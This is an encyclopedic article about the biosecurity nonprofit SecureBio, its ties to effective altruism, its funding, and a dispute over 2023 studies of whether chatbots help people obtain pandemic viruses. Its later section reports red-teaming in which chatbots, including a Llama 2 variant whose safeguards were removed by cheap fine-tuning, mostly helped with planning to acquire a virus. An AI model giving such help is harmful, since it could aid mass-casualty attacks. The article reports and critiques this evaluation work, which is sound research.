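# SecureBio and the effective altruism movement

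## The idea of catastrophic biological risk and SecureBio's origins, to 2022

SecureBio is a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that works to prevent catastrophic pandemics. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), co-founded it in 2022. Its staff build early warning systems for new diseases and test how much AI models could help someone misuse biology. SecureBio has had close ties from the beginning to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with money and careers, and acts on the answers.

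Effective altruism (EA) took shape around 2010, and its early advice was mostly about which global poverty charities save the most lives for a given sum. Part of the movement then took up longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. If humanity survives, future people may far outnumber those alive today, so longtermists put great weight on preventing extinction or permanent collapse. This is largely why pandemics became an EA concern. The worst pandemics fall under the term global catastrophic biological risk (GCBR), the risk of a biological event, natural or deliberate, so severe that it overwhelms governments and does lasting damage to civilization.

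### How biosecurity became a cause

Open Philanthropy, a large EA-aligned funder renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, already had a biosecurity programme in 2017, when Claire Zabel, then on its staff, explained its thinking to an EA audience in *Biosecurity as an EA Cause Area*. She said it was worried about an event that would kill or disable a larger share of humanity than either world war or the 1918 influenza, which implies deaths in the hundreds of millions or billions. She considered Ebola and Zika tragedies, but saw nothing to suggest that they could bring down civilization.

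Its staff guessed that deliberate attacks were the most likely source of such an event, followed by laboratory accidents and then natural outbreaks. They ranked natural outbreaks last because no natural disease has recently brought civilization near collapse, and Zabel knew of only one confirmed case of a pathogen driving a mammal species extinct. But Zabel noted that people now travel much more and depend on distant suppliers, and that the historical record also contains very few deliberate attacks. Zabel said the audience should treat all of it as "somewhat preliminary and uncertain."

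Zabel also used the talk to recruit effective altruists into biosecurity. Biosecurity researchers had until recently considered it almost taboo to discuss events with more than a million deaths, Zabel said, and money was so short that young people struggled to enter the field. Effective altruists could bring a concern for future generations, a habit of ranking priorities explicitly, and a willingness to do research without publishing it widely. Zabel still thought AI was the larger threat to the long-run future.

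### The argument and its numbers

The GCBR argument starts from the death tolls of past pandemics. In an October 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice from an EA viewpoint, Esvelt said the 1918 influenza killed 50 to 100 million people and COVID-19 killed about 20 million, counting indirect deaths. COVID-19 killed less than 1% of the people it infected. In *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, a 2022 interview in Asterisk, Esvelt asked readers to imagine a virus 10, 20 or 50 times as lethal.

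The next claim is that a malicious person faces fewer and fewer obstacles to obtaining such a virus. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, the white paper that supplied SecureBio's founding framework, Esvelt (2022) estimated that a cutting-edge laboratory advance takes about one year to reproduce elsewhere, five years to reach undergraduates and 12 to 13 years to reach high school students. Esvelt also estimated that some 30,000 people with doctorates already had the skills to assemble a virus. American universities had awarded about 2,500 virology doctorates in 20 years, and at least three times as many scientists in neighbouring fields also work with viruses, which makes about 10,000 people. The United States trains about a third of the world's total, so the worldwide figure is about 30,000. Esvelt wrote that in 2022 these people did not yet know of any virus likely to start a new pandemic.

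Many biosecurity scholars reject this step. They stress tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that no written protocol conveys. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, criticized the way policy discussions presented the threat from synthetic biology, and in a separate study Jefferson and colleagues predicted that any real attack would use a poorly suited strain and crude methods, with far fewer casualties than the usual scenarios. These scholars were addressing the wider field, years before SecureBio existed. Esvelt replied that protocol writers set out precisely to make tacit knowledge unnecessary, and that the speed at which techniques spread suggests they have broadly succeeded. This answers part of the objection. Esvelt's argument needs only trained virologists, not amateurs, but a count of doctorates is still not a count of people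 who could carry out an attack unaided. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, murderous intent and a graduate-trained virologist, and its attempt to weaponize anthrax failed. (Whether AI models now supply the missing skill is a later dispute.)

The third step gives the worst outcomes a weight in proportion to their size, even if they are improbable. Here the conclusion depends heavily on the probability. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in the 2020 book *The Precipice*, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over the coming century, against 1 in 10,000 for natural ones. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median biology expert gave human extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 a chance of about 1 per cent. The median superforecaster, a generalist with a strong record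 of prediction, gave it about 0.01 per cent. (Ord's figure also covers permanent collapse, so the three are not strictly comparable.)

Suppose that a programme costs $1 billion and removes one hundredth of the risk, and that the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive.

| Estimate | Probability | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | 1 in 30 | 267 million | 2.7 million | $375 |
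| Tournament experts, 2022 | 1% | 80 million | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 800,000 | 8,000 | $125,000 |

Good malaria charities save a life for a few thousand dollars. The programme costs less per life saved on the first two estimates, and far more on the third. Longtermism changes the third result. If extinction would also prevent a trillion future lives, the superforecasters' probability yields another million expected lives saved, at about $1,000 each. So someone who accepts the lowest figure can still favour biosecurity, but only by counting people who do not yet exist. Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) argued that longtermists overcount these people. For example, if other dangers are likely to end humanity anyway, averting one pandemic secures a much shorter future than longtermists assume. A December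 2025 reply, *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, disputes this.

Newer estimates concern events thousands of times smaller than the ones Zabel described. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, released in July 2025, surveyed 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI models gained certain capabilities. At a constant 0.3 per cent, the chance of at least one such epidemic in a century is about 26 per cent.

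David Thorstad, a philosopher and critic of effective altruism, also attacked Ord's probability directly. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, a December 2023 post, he searched Ord's chapter for the argument behind 1 in 30 and found very little. Medieval plagues killed a quarter to a half of the people in whole regions, and civilization recovered. The Soviet weapons programme employed 9,000 scientists, yet an expert whom Thorstad quotes concluded that it never produced a weapon that would change the outcome of a battle. Thorstad objects that "questions are not arguments", because what remains is mostly a question about what will happen once more people have the tools.

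One reader replied that Ord's estimate runs to 2100, and that nobody can have empirical evidence about the biology of 2085. That is a fair explanation for the missing evidence, but it gives no reason to prefer 1 in 30 to 1 in 3,000. Thorstad also overreaches when he claims that most experts are deeply sceptical, since he quotes only a few groups of them. As a commenter on *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* noted, he mostly disputes existential catastrophe, and a pandemic could fall far short of that and still kill a great many people. Thorstad's post names neither Esvelt nor SecureBio, and Esvelt's case does not require Ord's number. The white paper calls civilizational collapse not "even especially likely" and argues that governments should no more accept a tiny chance of it than of nuclear war.

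The last step is a design rule that defences should work even when the pathogen isn't known in advance. An attacker can pick or alter an agent to get past existing tests and vaccines. New vaccines come too late, even under plans to have one ready within 100 days. Esvelt noted that the omicron variant infected a quarter of the United States and as much as half of Europe in the 100 days after scientists first sequenced it.

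### From gene drives to an observatory

Esvelt came to these questions through his work on gene drives, genetic changes that nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit, instead of the usual half. In 2013 he worked out how to build them with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. A gene drive released into the wild can spread through a whole population. The technique might help eliminate malaria, but it also meant that a single researcher could, in principle, alter a wild species without asking anyone.

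Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, complained that experts tend to discuss safety after a hazardous event instead of before it. He proposed that scientists in a few fields, including gene drives, register their experiments in advance and let peers advise on the plans. An information hazard is published information that someone could use to cause harm. Esvelt told MIT News that nobody thinks the blueprints for nuclear weapons should be public, but that scientists collectively believe virus genomes should be.

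In 2021 Esvelt, Michael McLaren and Adam Marblestone coordinated a proposal for what would become SecureBio's largest early project. *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* (Nucleic Acid Observatory Consortium, 2021) called for continuous metagenomic sequencing of sewage and rivers, which means reading all the genetic material in a sample without choosing beforehand what to look for. Ordinary tests detect only what their designers expected. The proposed Nucleic Acid Observatory (NAO) would look for genetic sequences that were becoming more common, as a pathogen's do at some stage of every pandemic.

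Technicians would filter the water, then extract and sequence the DNA and RNA. Software would split the sequences into stretches of roughly 30 to 40 genetic letters, called k-mers, and check whether the count of any k-mer was growing exponentially across samples. Because fragments of the same virus would increase together, analysts could join overlapping ones to identify the source, then look for it at other sites with more sensitive targeted tests. In a hypothetical case, a new virus contributes one in every billion fragments. The consortium assumed about a billion reads per sample, so a sample would contain on average one fragment of the virus, which is indistinguishable from noise. If infections doubled every three days, a sample taken a month later would contain about a thousand.

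This matters most for a stealth pathogen, one that infects many people before anyone notices because early infection causes no distinctive illness. Esvelt's example, in *Kevin Esvelt on cults that want to kill everyone*, is a respiratory virus that behaves like HIV and spreads around the world years before the first deaths, so doctors would have nothing to report. The claim that the observatory could catch "any" such agent was still a prediction in 2021, and testing it would be expensive. The consortium estimated $325 million a year to cover all 328 American ports of entry, $700 million with the major river basins added, and $5 billion to $15 billion for a complete system that also covered major towns and cities and most international airports.

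A familiar objection from public health is that biodefence spends money on hypothetical attacks that could go to fighting ordinary disease. This objection has less force against this project than against most. The consortium began its proposal with COVID-19 and also covered invasive species and crop diseases. Its precedent was a natural outbreak in 2013, when Israeli monitors found poliovirus in the sewage of the town of Rahat and a vaccination campaign stopped it before any child was paralysed. SecureBio describes its aim as defence against any catastrophic pandemic, "whether natural or engineered." So if Thorstad is right about engineered pandemics, an observatory loses only part of its value. The objection is stronger for diseases that are already widespread, such as malaria and tuberculosis, because nobody needs early warning of them. The design's focus on airports and silent infections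 also reflects a worry about attackers.

### Delay, Detect, Defend

The November 2022 white paper made the observatory part of a larger plan. Esvelt sorted potential adversaries into powerful nations, rogue states, extremists who want leverage, and zealots who want mass death. Threats of retaliation can restrain the first three to some degree but not zealots, so the plan begins with keeping dangerous capabilities out of reach.

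*Delay* means slowing the spread of those capabilities. Esvelt proposed a treaty against experiments that identify pandemic-capable viruses, modelled on nuclear test bans, along with liability and insurance for research that could cause a catastrophe. He also wanted all synthetic DNA orders screened for hazards, which he estimated could cut unauthorized access more than a hundredfold.

*Detect* refers to the observatory. A new, cheaper option, sequencing wastewater or air filters at major air hubs worldwide, might cost as little as tens of millions of dollars a year.

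*Defend* means making society hard to infect, since medicines may arrive late or not at all. By Esvelt's count, just over a tenth of Americans maintain the supply of food, water, power, policing, healthcare and critical manufactured goods. Comfortable, reliable respirators would let them keep working through a lethal pandemic. For everyone else, he proposed lamps that emit far-UVC, ultraviolet light at a wavelength that kills airborne microbes but hardly penetrates skin or eyes. Laboratory results were good, but Esvelt acknowledged that no one had tested whether the lamps reduce infections among people.

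SecureBio still calls this its founding framework, but its own work has narrowed. DNA screening moved to SecureDNA, an independent Swiss foundation, and SecureBio says it has no active work on physical defences. This changes how the criticism applies to SecureBio, because the "delay" part of the framework depends most on the belief that skilled people might soon cause pandemics on purpose. Delay is also the part on which critics name Esvelt. *Experts Debate the Risks of Made-to-Order DNA*, a 2022 article in Undark magazine that SecureBio lists among its media coverage, includes experts who object to his advocacy on synthetic DNA.

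### Esvelt and effective altruism

Effective altruists were reading and funding Esvelt well before SecureBio existed. Open Philanthropy began funding his biosecurity research in 2019, according to Ornes's *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. In *Mitigating catastrophic biorisks* (2020), a talk at the online EA conference EAGxVirtual, Esvelt used DNA screening to show how thoughtful people might discuss such dangers without spreading information hazards. The EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, published the talk that September. The white paper's acknowledgements thank Zabel and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, both of Open Philanthropy. When a user named Jeremy posted the paper on the Forum, a commenter called its framework the best they knew for understanding practical work on GCBRs. Esvelt returned to the plan at EA Global in Boston with *Screening all DNA synthesis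 and reliably detecting stealth pandemics* (2023).

It is unclear whether Esvelt considers himself an effective altruist, and none of this makes him one. His biography in the white paper lists gene drives, MIT, SecureBio and SecureDNA, but does not mention the movement. In the paper, he gives a scientist's reasons for taking the danger seriously: reverence for the truth, and the precedents of nuclear weapons and climate change. He told 80,000 Hours that as a teenager he was "a fairly radical environmentalist" with limited sympathy for humanity's claims over other species.

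## Staff, first grants and recommendations, 2022 to early 2024

### How the early staff arrived

SecureBio's largest project, the Nucleic Acid Observatory (NAO), advertised for staff on the EA Forum while it was still part of MIT. On 29 April 2022 Will Bradshaw, Michael McLaren and Anjali Gopal posted *Announcing the Nucleic Acid Observatory project for early detection of catastrophic biothreats*. The NAO then belonged to Esvelt's research group, Sculpting Evolution, and SecureBio later took it over in phases. The three argued that if cases double every few days, an outbreak noticed a few doublings earlier takes a fraction of the resources to contain, and that governments might have kept COVID-19 out of many more countries had they acted a few weeks sooner. They described themselves as "a small team, but well-funded and growing rapidly." They wanted full-time researchers and laboratory support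 staff, and hoped to start field trials by the autumn.

Jeff Kaufman joined six weeks later. He had returned to Google as a software engineer in 2017 to earn to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. His blog post *Leaving Google, Joining the Nucleic Acid Observatory* (2022) includes a timeline of how he changed his mind. In late March an informal conversation with EA friends got him thinking about more directly useful work. Two days later one of them, who worked at 80,000 Hours, emailed to suggest biology, which he could do in person and in Boston. On 31 March he wrote that with "so much more money available in the EA movement" he was again considering something other than earning to give.

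He wrote to Bradshaw on 4 April. On 8 April he wrote to Chris Bakerlee at Open Philanthropy, who gave him advice and suggested people to talk to. He spent the second half of April in Britain, where his wife attended an EA Global conference and he discussed his options with quite a few people. In May he worked through reading lists that 80,000 Hours links to, and talked seriously with three possible employers: the NAO, SecureDNA and a company called Alvea. He chose the NAO on 4 June and started on 13 June.

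Kaufman had contacted Bradshaw more than three weeks before the job advert appeared, and the two first met to talk on the day it went up. He found the job mainly through personal contacts, and nearly all the ones he lists came through the movement. He was "quite mixed" about how the new emphasis on careers had made EA more demanding, though he thought it had pushed him in a good direction. He kept donating, and his family gave away half its income that year.

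While he was still deciding, Kaufman asked in the comments under the NAO announcement how long the system would take from collecting a sample to finishing the analysis. He got no estimate until August 2026, when he answered the question himself. He expected it to take about three days by mid-2027, most of it spent on shipping, preparing and sequencing the sample. By then he also thought speed mattered less than his question had implied. If infections double every three days, a system that is twice as sensitive can detect the outbreak three days earlier, so it can take three days longer to report and still do about as well. This doesn't hold for a system sensitive enough to catch the very first cases, but nobody can afford one yet. Past a certain point, doubling the sensitivity roughly doubles the cost.

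Two other early employees described their backgrounds in a call on 30 January 2024 with SoGive, a group that advises major donors. According to SoGive's *Call notes with SecureBio*, Tiffany Tzeng, the operations manager, had studied moral philosophy and worked as a product manager at the online retailer Wayfair. Her engagement with EA led her to look for longtermist work, and she joined around mid-2022. Ben Mueller, the chief operating officer, had run strategy and operations at a financial technology company. He joined around the start of 2022, when SecureBio was little more than the Delay, Detect, Defend framework. The notes do not mention EA as a route to his joining, but this is not evidence of his views on it.

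Two of the three people whose routes to SecureBio are on record came through the movement. This is thin evidence about the rest of the staff. Intellispect's *Securebio Inc*, a summary of tax data, lists eight employees at the end of 2023 and may leave out NAO staff who were still on MIT's payroll. The three are also not a random sample, because Kaufman was writing for readers who follow EA and SoGive's notes appeared on the EA Forum. The evidence shows that people were joining SecureBio through the movement from its first year, but not that most of the staff came that way. It shows even less about the scientists, who may well have come from university laboratories.

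### The FTX grant

Some of the new money that Kaufman had noticed came from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried. The FTX Future Fund, its longtermist grantmaker, launched in late February 2022 and invited applications for three weeks. In its first public update, the FTX Future Fund (2022) reported receiving over 1,700 applications and funding 69 of them, for about $26 million. SecureBio received one of the larger awards, $1.2 million to hire several key staff. The fund described the project as covering all three parts of Delay, Detect, Defend.

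The award was a vote of confidence, but a quick one, since the fund decided most applications within about two weeks. The fund had hoped to attract founders from outside its own circles, but most of the interesting applications came from people already working in its areas of interest or from the EA community. It listed Esvelt's among the ambitious proposals from that community, though Esvelt may not have described it that way. One commenter thought three weeks was too short for anyone outside EA networks to hear of the call and work out a fundable idea, which seems right.

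In November 2022 FTX went bankrupt amid allegations of fraud. The FTX Future Fund team resigned, saying that it could no longer process grants, and warned that many promised grants would probably go unpaid. Bankman-Fried had directed tens of millions of dollars to pandemic preparedness, and many of those projects lost their funding overnight, as Cheney (2022) reported in *What will FTX's collapse mean for global health and development?*

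The sources consulted do not show whether SecureBio received the $1.2 million or returned any of it. Under American bankruptcy law, an estate can try to reclaim payments made in the 90 days before the filing, as MalaysiaNow (2023) explained in a report on researchers with FTX grants. FTX filed on 11 November, so the 90 days began in mid-August. The Future Fund had announced SecureBio's grant by June, and if it paid promptly, the money fell outside that window, though claims alleging fraud can reach further back. In February 2023 FTX asked all recipients of its money to return it by the end of the month and threatened legal action against those who refused. A later EA Forum post, *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, said the time limit for suing grantees had passed, though this was less certain for those outside the United States.

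Other grantees were more open about what they did. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety nonprofit, said in *Funding from FTX* that it would set its grant aside, and in 2024 it returned the money to the bankruptcy estate, minus legal and administrative costs. ARC called the decision fairly easy because it had spent little of the money and had other supporters. It thought the moral question was harder for organizations that had already spent theirs. SecureBio's grant was for hiring, so if the money arrived early, SecureBio had probably spent some of it on salaries.

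The collapse also led to one of the first public attacks on this kind of funding. Cheney quotes the virologist Angela Rasmussen, who charged that some of Bankman-Fried's biosecurity spending had gone to dubious companies that implied virologists might start pandemics on purpose, and that the effort amounted to "antagonizing legitimate virology research." Cheney's article does not mention SecureBio, but the charge is relevant to Esvelt's argument, in which he counts trained virologists among the people able to assemble a pandemic virus.

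### Open Philanthropy and the other early funders

In the month that FTX failed, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,420,937 over three years for SecureBio's research on reducing risks from advanced biotechnology. It is unclear whether the grant was meant as a rescue. Open Philanthropy said that month that it might help organizations hurt by FTX's collapse, but the grant's public description does not mention FTX, and a grant of this size may well have been under discussion for months.

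A second grant followed in August 2023, for a project on pathogen early warning led by Kaufman. Open Philanthropy first listed it at $340,000 and raised the figure to $570,000 in October 2024. One of the funder's employees had earlier advised Kaufman on his career. Nothing suggests that anything improper happened, but the overlap shows how small the field was, with the same few people giving career advice, making grants and doing the work.

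Grantable's *Securebio Inc*, which compiles funders' tax filings, lists six grants to SecureBio for 2023. Good Ventures, a foundation, funds most of what Open Philanthropy recommends.

| Funder | Stated purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures Foundation | Reducing risks from advanced biotechnologies | $1,420,937 |
| Aphorism Foundation | General support | $1,160,000 |
| Founders Pledge | General support | $548,000 |
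| Waking Up Foundation | Pandemic prevention, detection and mitigation | $270,000 |
| Effective Ventures Foundation USA | Reducing existential risks | $60,000 |
| Rethink Charity | Research to prevent future pandemics | $36,922 |

These add up to about $3.5 million. Good Ventures, Founders Pledge, Effective Ventures and Rethink Charity, which all have clear ties to effective altruism, gave $2.07 million of this, or 59%. SecureBio's total revenue for 2023 was $4.3 million, according to Intellispect, so these four supplied roughly half of it. The share from funders tied to effective altruism could be higher, since the filings don't show why the other two foundations gave, and the remaining $800,000 or so may include gifts from individual effective altruists. The figures cover only one year but appear to include all three years of the Open Philanthropy grant. None of the listed funders is an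 FTX entity, but a grant paid in 2022 would not appear in these figures.

### The advisers and their reasons

Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that helps entrepreneurs give away part of their wealth, published the fullest public case for donating to SecureBio. It announced its recommendation in *New research and recommendations on catastrophic biological risks*, alongside a long guide to the field by Christian Ruhl, then its lead on global catastrophic risks. Ruhl was still interviewing people for the guide in June 2023.

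The guide, *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, sets out what Founders Pledge calls "impact multipliers." These are rules of thumb for finding the grants that will do the most good when nobody can measure the results directly. The most important is to focus on the worst cases, because deaths from outbreaks follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the worst pandemic outweighs many smaller ones combined. Other multipliers favour:

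- defences that work against any pathogen, and against natural as well as engineered ones
- prevention over response
- advocacy that moves government money
- projects with near-term benefits that can keep political support
- work that would be of little use to an attacker and that avoids information hazards

Founders Pledge's *SecureBio* recommends the organization mainly for its strong focus on the most extreme events and for Esvelt's strengths as "a security-minded scientist." Founders Pledge said that several experts and policymakers had confirmed this to it, and that SecureBio satisfied all of the multipliers. Founders Pledge wanted to see more policy advocacy, and it advised unrestricted gifts that would help expand the team working on the misuse of large language models.

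Founders Pledge conducted interviews and assessed SecureBio against stated criteria, but a multiplier measures whether a project is the right kind rather than whether it works. SecureBio was about a year old and had few results to assess, so perhaps no adviser could have done much better. The criteria were also not fully independent of SecureBio. Ruhl's guide cites Esvelt's white paper and borrows his term for pandemic-proof protective equipment, and Founders Pledge offered Esvelt's own writing on information hazards as evidence that SecureBio met the criterion on that subject. An organization built on Esvelt's ideas will tend to score well on criteria that those ideas helped to shape. Those ideas only partly explain the criteria, though, since the emphasis on worst cases matches Founders Pledge's earlier work on climate change and nuclear war.

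Two outsiders, Joshua Monrad of Effective Giving and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of Open Philanthropy, reviewed the guide as a whole but did not audit SecureBio. Open Philanthropy was already funding SecureBio, and Esvelt had thanked Snyder-Beattie in the white paper. Founders Pledge had also given SecureBio money, and Grantable lists a further $342,159 from it in 2024. This funding might make Founders Pledge's judgement less impartial, though it also means that it acted on its own advice.

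The overlap between adviser and funder grew later. Open Philanthropy's *Christian Ruhl* dates Ruhl's move to its biosecurity team to June 2025, too late to have affected the recommendation. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists Ruhl and Bakerlee as colleagues in 2026. It is unclear whether Ruhl gave up managing Founders Pledge's catastrophic risks fund, which has made grants to SecureBio. Open Philanthropy described that role as a past one, but the author note on Ruhl's guide says he has managed the fund "since the fund's inception in 2022."

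SoGive arranged the January 2024 call with SecureBio after seeing Founders Pledge's recommendation, and asked about money and alternatives. SecureBio said that extra donations would do the most good in its testing of AI models. That work cost $700,000 for six months, which covered a team lead, a policy scientist, a research assistant, outside contractors and some others. SecureBio could pay for it from core funds only until March or April. At $1.4 million a year, the AI team alone would have used up Open Philanthropy's three-year grant in about a year. Most of the team were contractors, and SecureBio said it could slow the work down and restart it later, which made the gap less dangerous.

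SoGive also asked who would do this work if SecureBio did not. SecureBio answered that the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and the RAND Corporation had similar projects, but that neither shared its focus on threats that spread exponentially. AI companies could hire their own safety teams, but SecureBio expected internal friction to get in the way. This answer is plausible, though any applicant would say something similar. By SecureBio's own account, two established organizations were already in the field, so the case for funding it depends on how much its narrower focus matters. SoGive reported SecureBio's answer without testing it. It did say that conversations with other experts supported another of SecureBio's claims, that most biotechnology researchers lack a security mindset.

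The notes also contained an error about Esvelt, who was first described as having a doctorate in international relations and a history of worrying about AI. SoGive corrected this after a reader pointed out that he is a biochemist.

Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to effective charities, lists SecureBio on its donation platform. The listing is a limited endorsement, because Giving What We Can does not evaluate individual charities. It accepts programmes like this one if public information suggests that they work on an important problem and take a reasonably promising approach. The only evidence of cost-effectiveness it offers is a grant from Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors, and it does not give the grant's date, amount or reasons. It also used to recommend the Founders Pledge fund that supports SecureBio. *Founders Pledge: Global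 Catastrophic Risks Fund* explains that Giving What We Can no longer does so because it now relies only on evaluators whose methods it has examined. It made no finding against the fund or SecureBio in changing this rule.

SecureBio still had a page on the 80,000 Hours job board in June 2026. The page describes SecureBio's projects but does not assess them, and it matters more for recruitment than as advice to donors.

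Of these four, only Founders Pledge made a formal recommendation based on its own research. Its page was still online in April 2026, and *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* lists SecureBio among the organizations Founders Pledge has vetted. But the page reflects a judgement from about 2023. It still calls SecureBio "a new organization" and cites work on germicidal light that SecureBio has since stopped. Giving What We Can's page, still online in December 2025, was also out of date. It led with protective equipment and listed SecureDNA, by then an independent foundation, as a SecureBio project.

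## The dispute over evidence on AI and bioweapons, 2023 to 2026

In early 2024, SecureBio sought money for AI testing that followed two small 2023 studies of whether AI chatbots could help someone obtain a pandemic virus. Esvelt was the senior author of both. Policy papers soon cited the first as evidence that chatbots could help. Critics replied that neither study's methods could determine whether they did.

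### The two 2023 papers

The first paper, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023), described an exercise in an MIT course called Safeguarding the Future. Three groups of three or four non-scientists spent an hour trying to get GPT-4 and other chatbots to explain how someone might choose and obtain a virus capable of causing a pandemic. Students with graduate training in science did not take part. The study's evidence was the groups' own reports of what they had learned.

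The chatbots named four candidate viruses and outlined ways to obtain them, mostly without refusing. The paper concludes that once scientists credibly identify a virus that could start a pandemic, AI will make it accessible to many people, including some with little laboratory experience. But it also says that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through causing a pandemic, and that none of the four viruses was especially likely to start one. It describes the work as a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous experiment.

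Soice and colleagues still made firm recommendations. They wanted outside experts to evaluate new models before release, AI companies to remove the most dangerous papers from their training data, and every DNA supplier to screen its orders. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe 2026), a review of the previous year by SecureBio's executive director and its director of AI, reports that the organization supplied AI companies with both evaluations and lists of topics to filter out. Soice and colleagues had therefore recommended two of the services that their own organization later provided. The advice may still be right, but this conflict of interest is a reason to ask for stronger evidence than a class exercise.

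The second paper was about open weights. A model's weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. For *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) recruited 17 people around Boston, from complete novices to graduate students in synthetic biology. Each had one to three hours with two versions of Meta's Llama 2, at the time the largest model with public weights. One version still had Meta's safeguards, and further training had removed them from the other.

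The participants tried to plan how to obtain a historical pandemic virus, which the researchers chose because most people now have some immunity to it. They had to pretend that they intended to kill people and say so openly in their requests. The researchers reasoned that a future model with reliable safeguards would refuse such blatant requests, as Meta's version mostly did, so the altered version would show what happens once someone removes the safeguards.

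The altered model nearly always tried to help. No participant finished with a complete plan, though one came very close. Where participants got stuck, the researchers questioned the altered model themselves and found that it could supply every missing piece. They wrote that it could guide a user along the easiest route in 30 minutes, "if that user can recognize and ignore inaccurate responses." That is a large condition, because a person who can spot the errors already knows a good deal of virology.

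Gopal and colleagues estimated that the computing to train Llama 2 cost $3 million to $6 million, while removing its safeguards cost about $200. They concluded that even perfect safeguards will not protect a capable model once its weights are public. They proposed that developers who release weights, or fail to secure them, should carry insurance and be liable for any catastrophe that results, much as owners of nuclear plants are.

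Open Philanthropy funded the second paper, according to its acknowledgements, and two of SecureBio's early employees, Tiffany Tzeng and Ben Mueller, were among its authors. The first paper names no funder, but Esvelt and the lead author, Emily Soice, both listed SecureBio as an affiliation, and Open Philanthropy had awarded SecureBio a $1.4 million grant about half a year earlier.

### The missing control group

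In November 2023 a pseudonymous writer called 1a3orn published a long critique on LessWrong, a discussion site whose readership overlaps with effective altruism. 1a3orn argued that anyone who wants to restrict open models because of bioweapons has to show at least that the model tells people something they could not easily learn from a search engine, a textbook or a video, and that a lack of information is what stops attackers. If 99.9% of the difficulty lies in materials, equipment and testing, even a model that taught the information perfectly would remove only the other 0.1%.

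Neither of the 2023 studies could show that AI helped people more than a search engine would, because neither had a control group that used only a search engine. 1a3orn illustrated the problem by imagining a world in which search engines arrived in 2020. Researchers there could run the same experiment, find that search engines help people locate dangerous information, and call for a ban on them. Few readers would accept that conclusion, and the 2023 studies offered no better grounds for a similar conclusion about AI.

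A co-author of the second paper replied on LessWrong and conceded much of this. The team had discussed a search-only group beforehand and decided against it. The co-author agreed that, without one, the paper does not establish that the open models of the time significantly increased the risk from non-experts. But the co-author stood by the claim about future models, arguing that people use AI because it acts as a cheap expert who answers follow-up questions, and that it doesn't matter if the same information is in journals somewhere. The co-author asked whether sceptics would bet that AI would have roughly no effect on pharmaceutical research in the next three to ten years and, if not, why bioweapons should be different.

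That is a fair question, but answering it does not require an experiment on Llama 2. The co-author partly conceded this, saying that the team could perhaps have made its case without the participants but thought policymakers would find a demonstration clearer. 1a3orn also argued that most questions that come up in a laboratory look innocent, so a well-guarded commercial model will answer them as readily as an altered open one. If the danger lies in ordinary tutoring, restricting open weights does little to reduce it.

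A SecureBio employee who had not worked on the paper gave what is probably the fairest short assessment. The employee said the paper mixed the claim that publishing a model's weights lets others strip its safeguards with the claim that models without safeguards already help people cause a pandemic. In the employee's view, it demonstrated the first pretty well and left the second open. The employee guessed that a group without AI would have done quite a bit worse, but the probability of this on a prediction market was only 17%.

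The authors revised the paper within weeks. In the abstract, they changed a warning about releasing the weights of "advanced" models to one about "future, more capable" models. They added that their extra training of the altered model on virology papers had not made it appreciably more capable. 1a3orn objected that they reported no comparison to support this.

Part of the dispute may be impossible to settle in public. Someone at SecureBio pointed out that biosecurity researchers withhold some of their evidence because publishing it would be dangerous, and admitted that this makes it harder to correct people who have misread such evidence. 1a3orn replied that an organization asking for laws based on secret evidence must be above reproach in everything it does show, and should pay trusted opponents to check its work.

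### Who funded and cited whom

The critique's more serious charge was about money. 1a3orn followed every citation concerning bioweapons in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI. These led to only one experiment on the question, the MIT class exercise, and to statements by AI companies that gave no data. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, had also cited the exercise. By 1a3orn's count, Open Philanthropy had given at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI and at least $4 million to the Center for AI Safety, on top of its grant to SecureBio. 1a3orn suggested that the studies lacked controls because of an unlucky oversight, or that Open Philanthropy had got the citations it wanted for a policy it already favoured, or that the truth was somewhere in between.

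The funding links are real. The citations were also circular, because Gopal and colleagues cited the Centre's report, which had cited Soice's paper. But they cited the report only for the claim that nobody can stop third parties from removing safeguards, a claim their own results support.

The charge about motive is much weaker. Commenters noted that Open Philanthropy had also paid for research arguing that AI is not an important contributor to biological risk, because an attacker's main limits are testing how an agent spreads in the real world and the logistics of dispersing it, and AI changes neither. 1a3orn had cited a sceptical paper by a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Open Philanthropy also funded. An employee of another grantee said the funder had suggested what to study only once in a year and a half.

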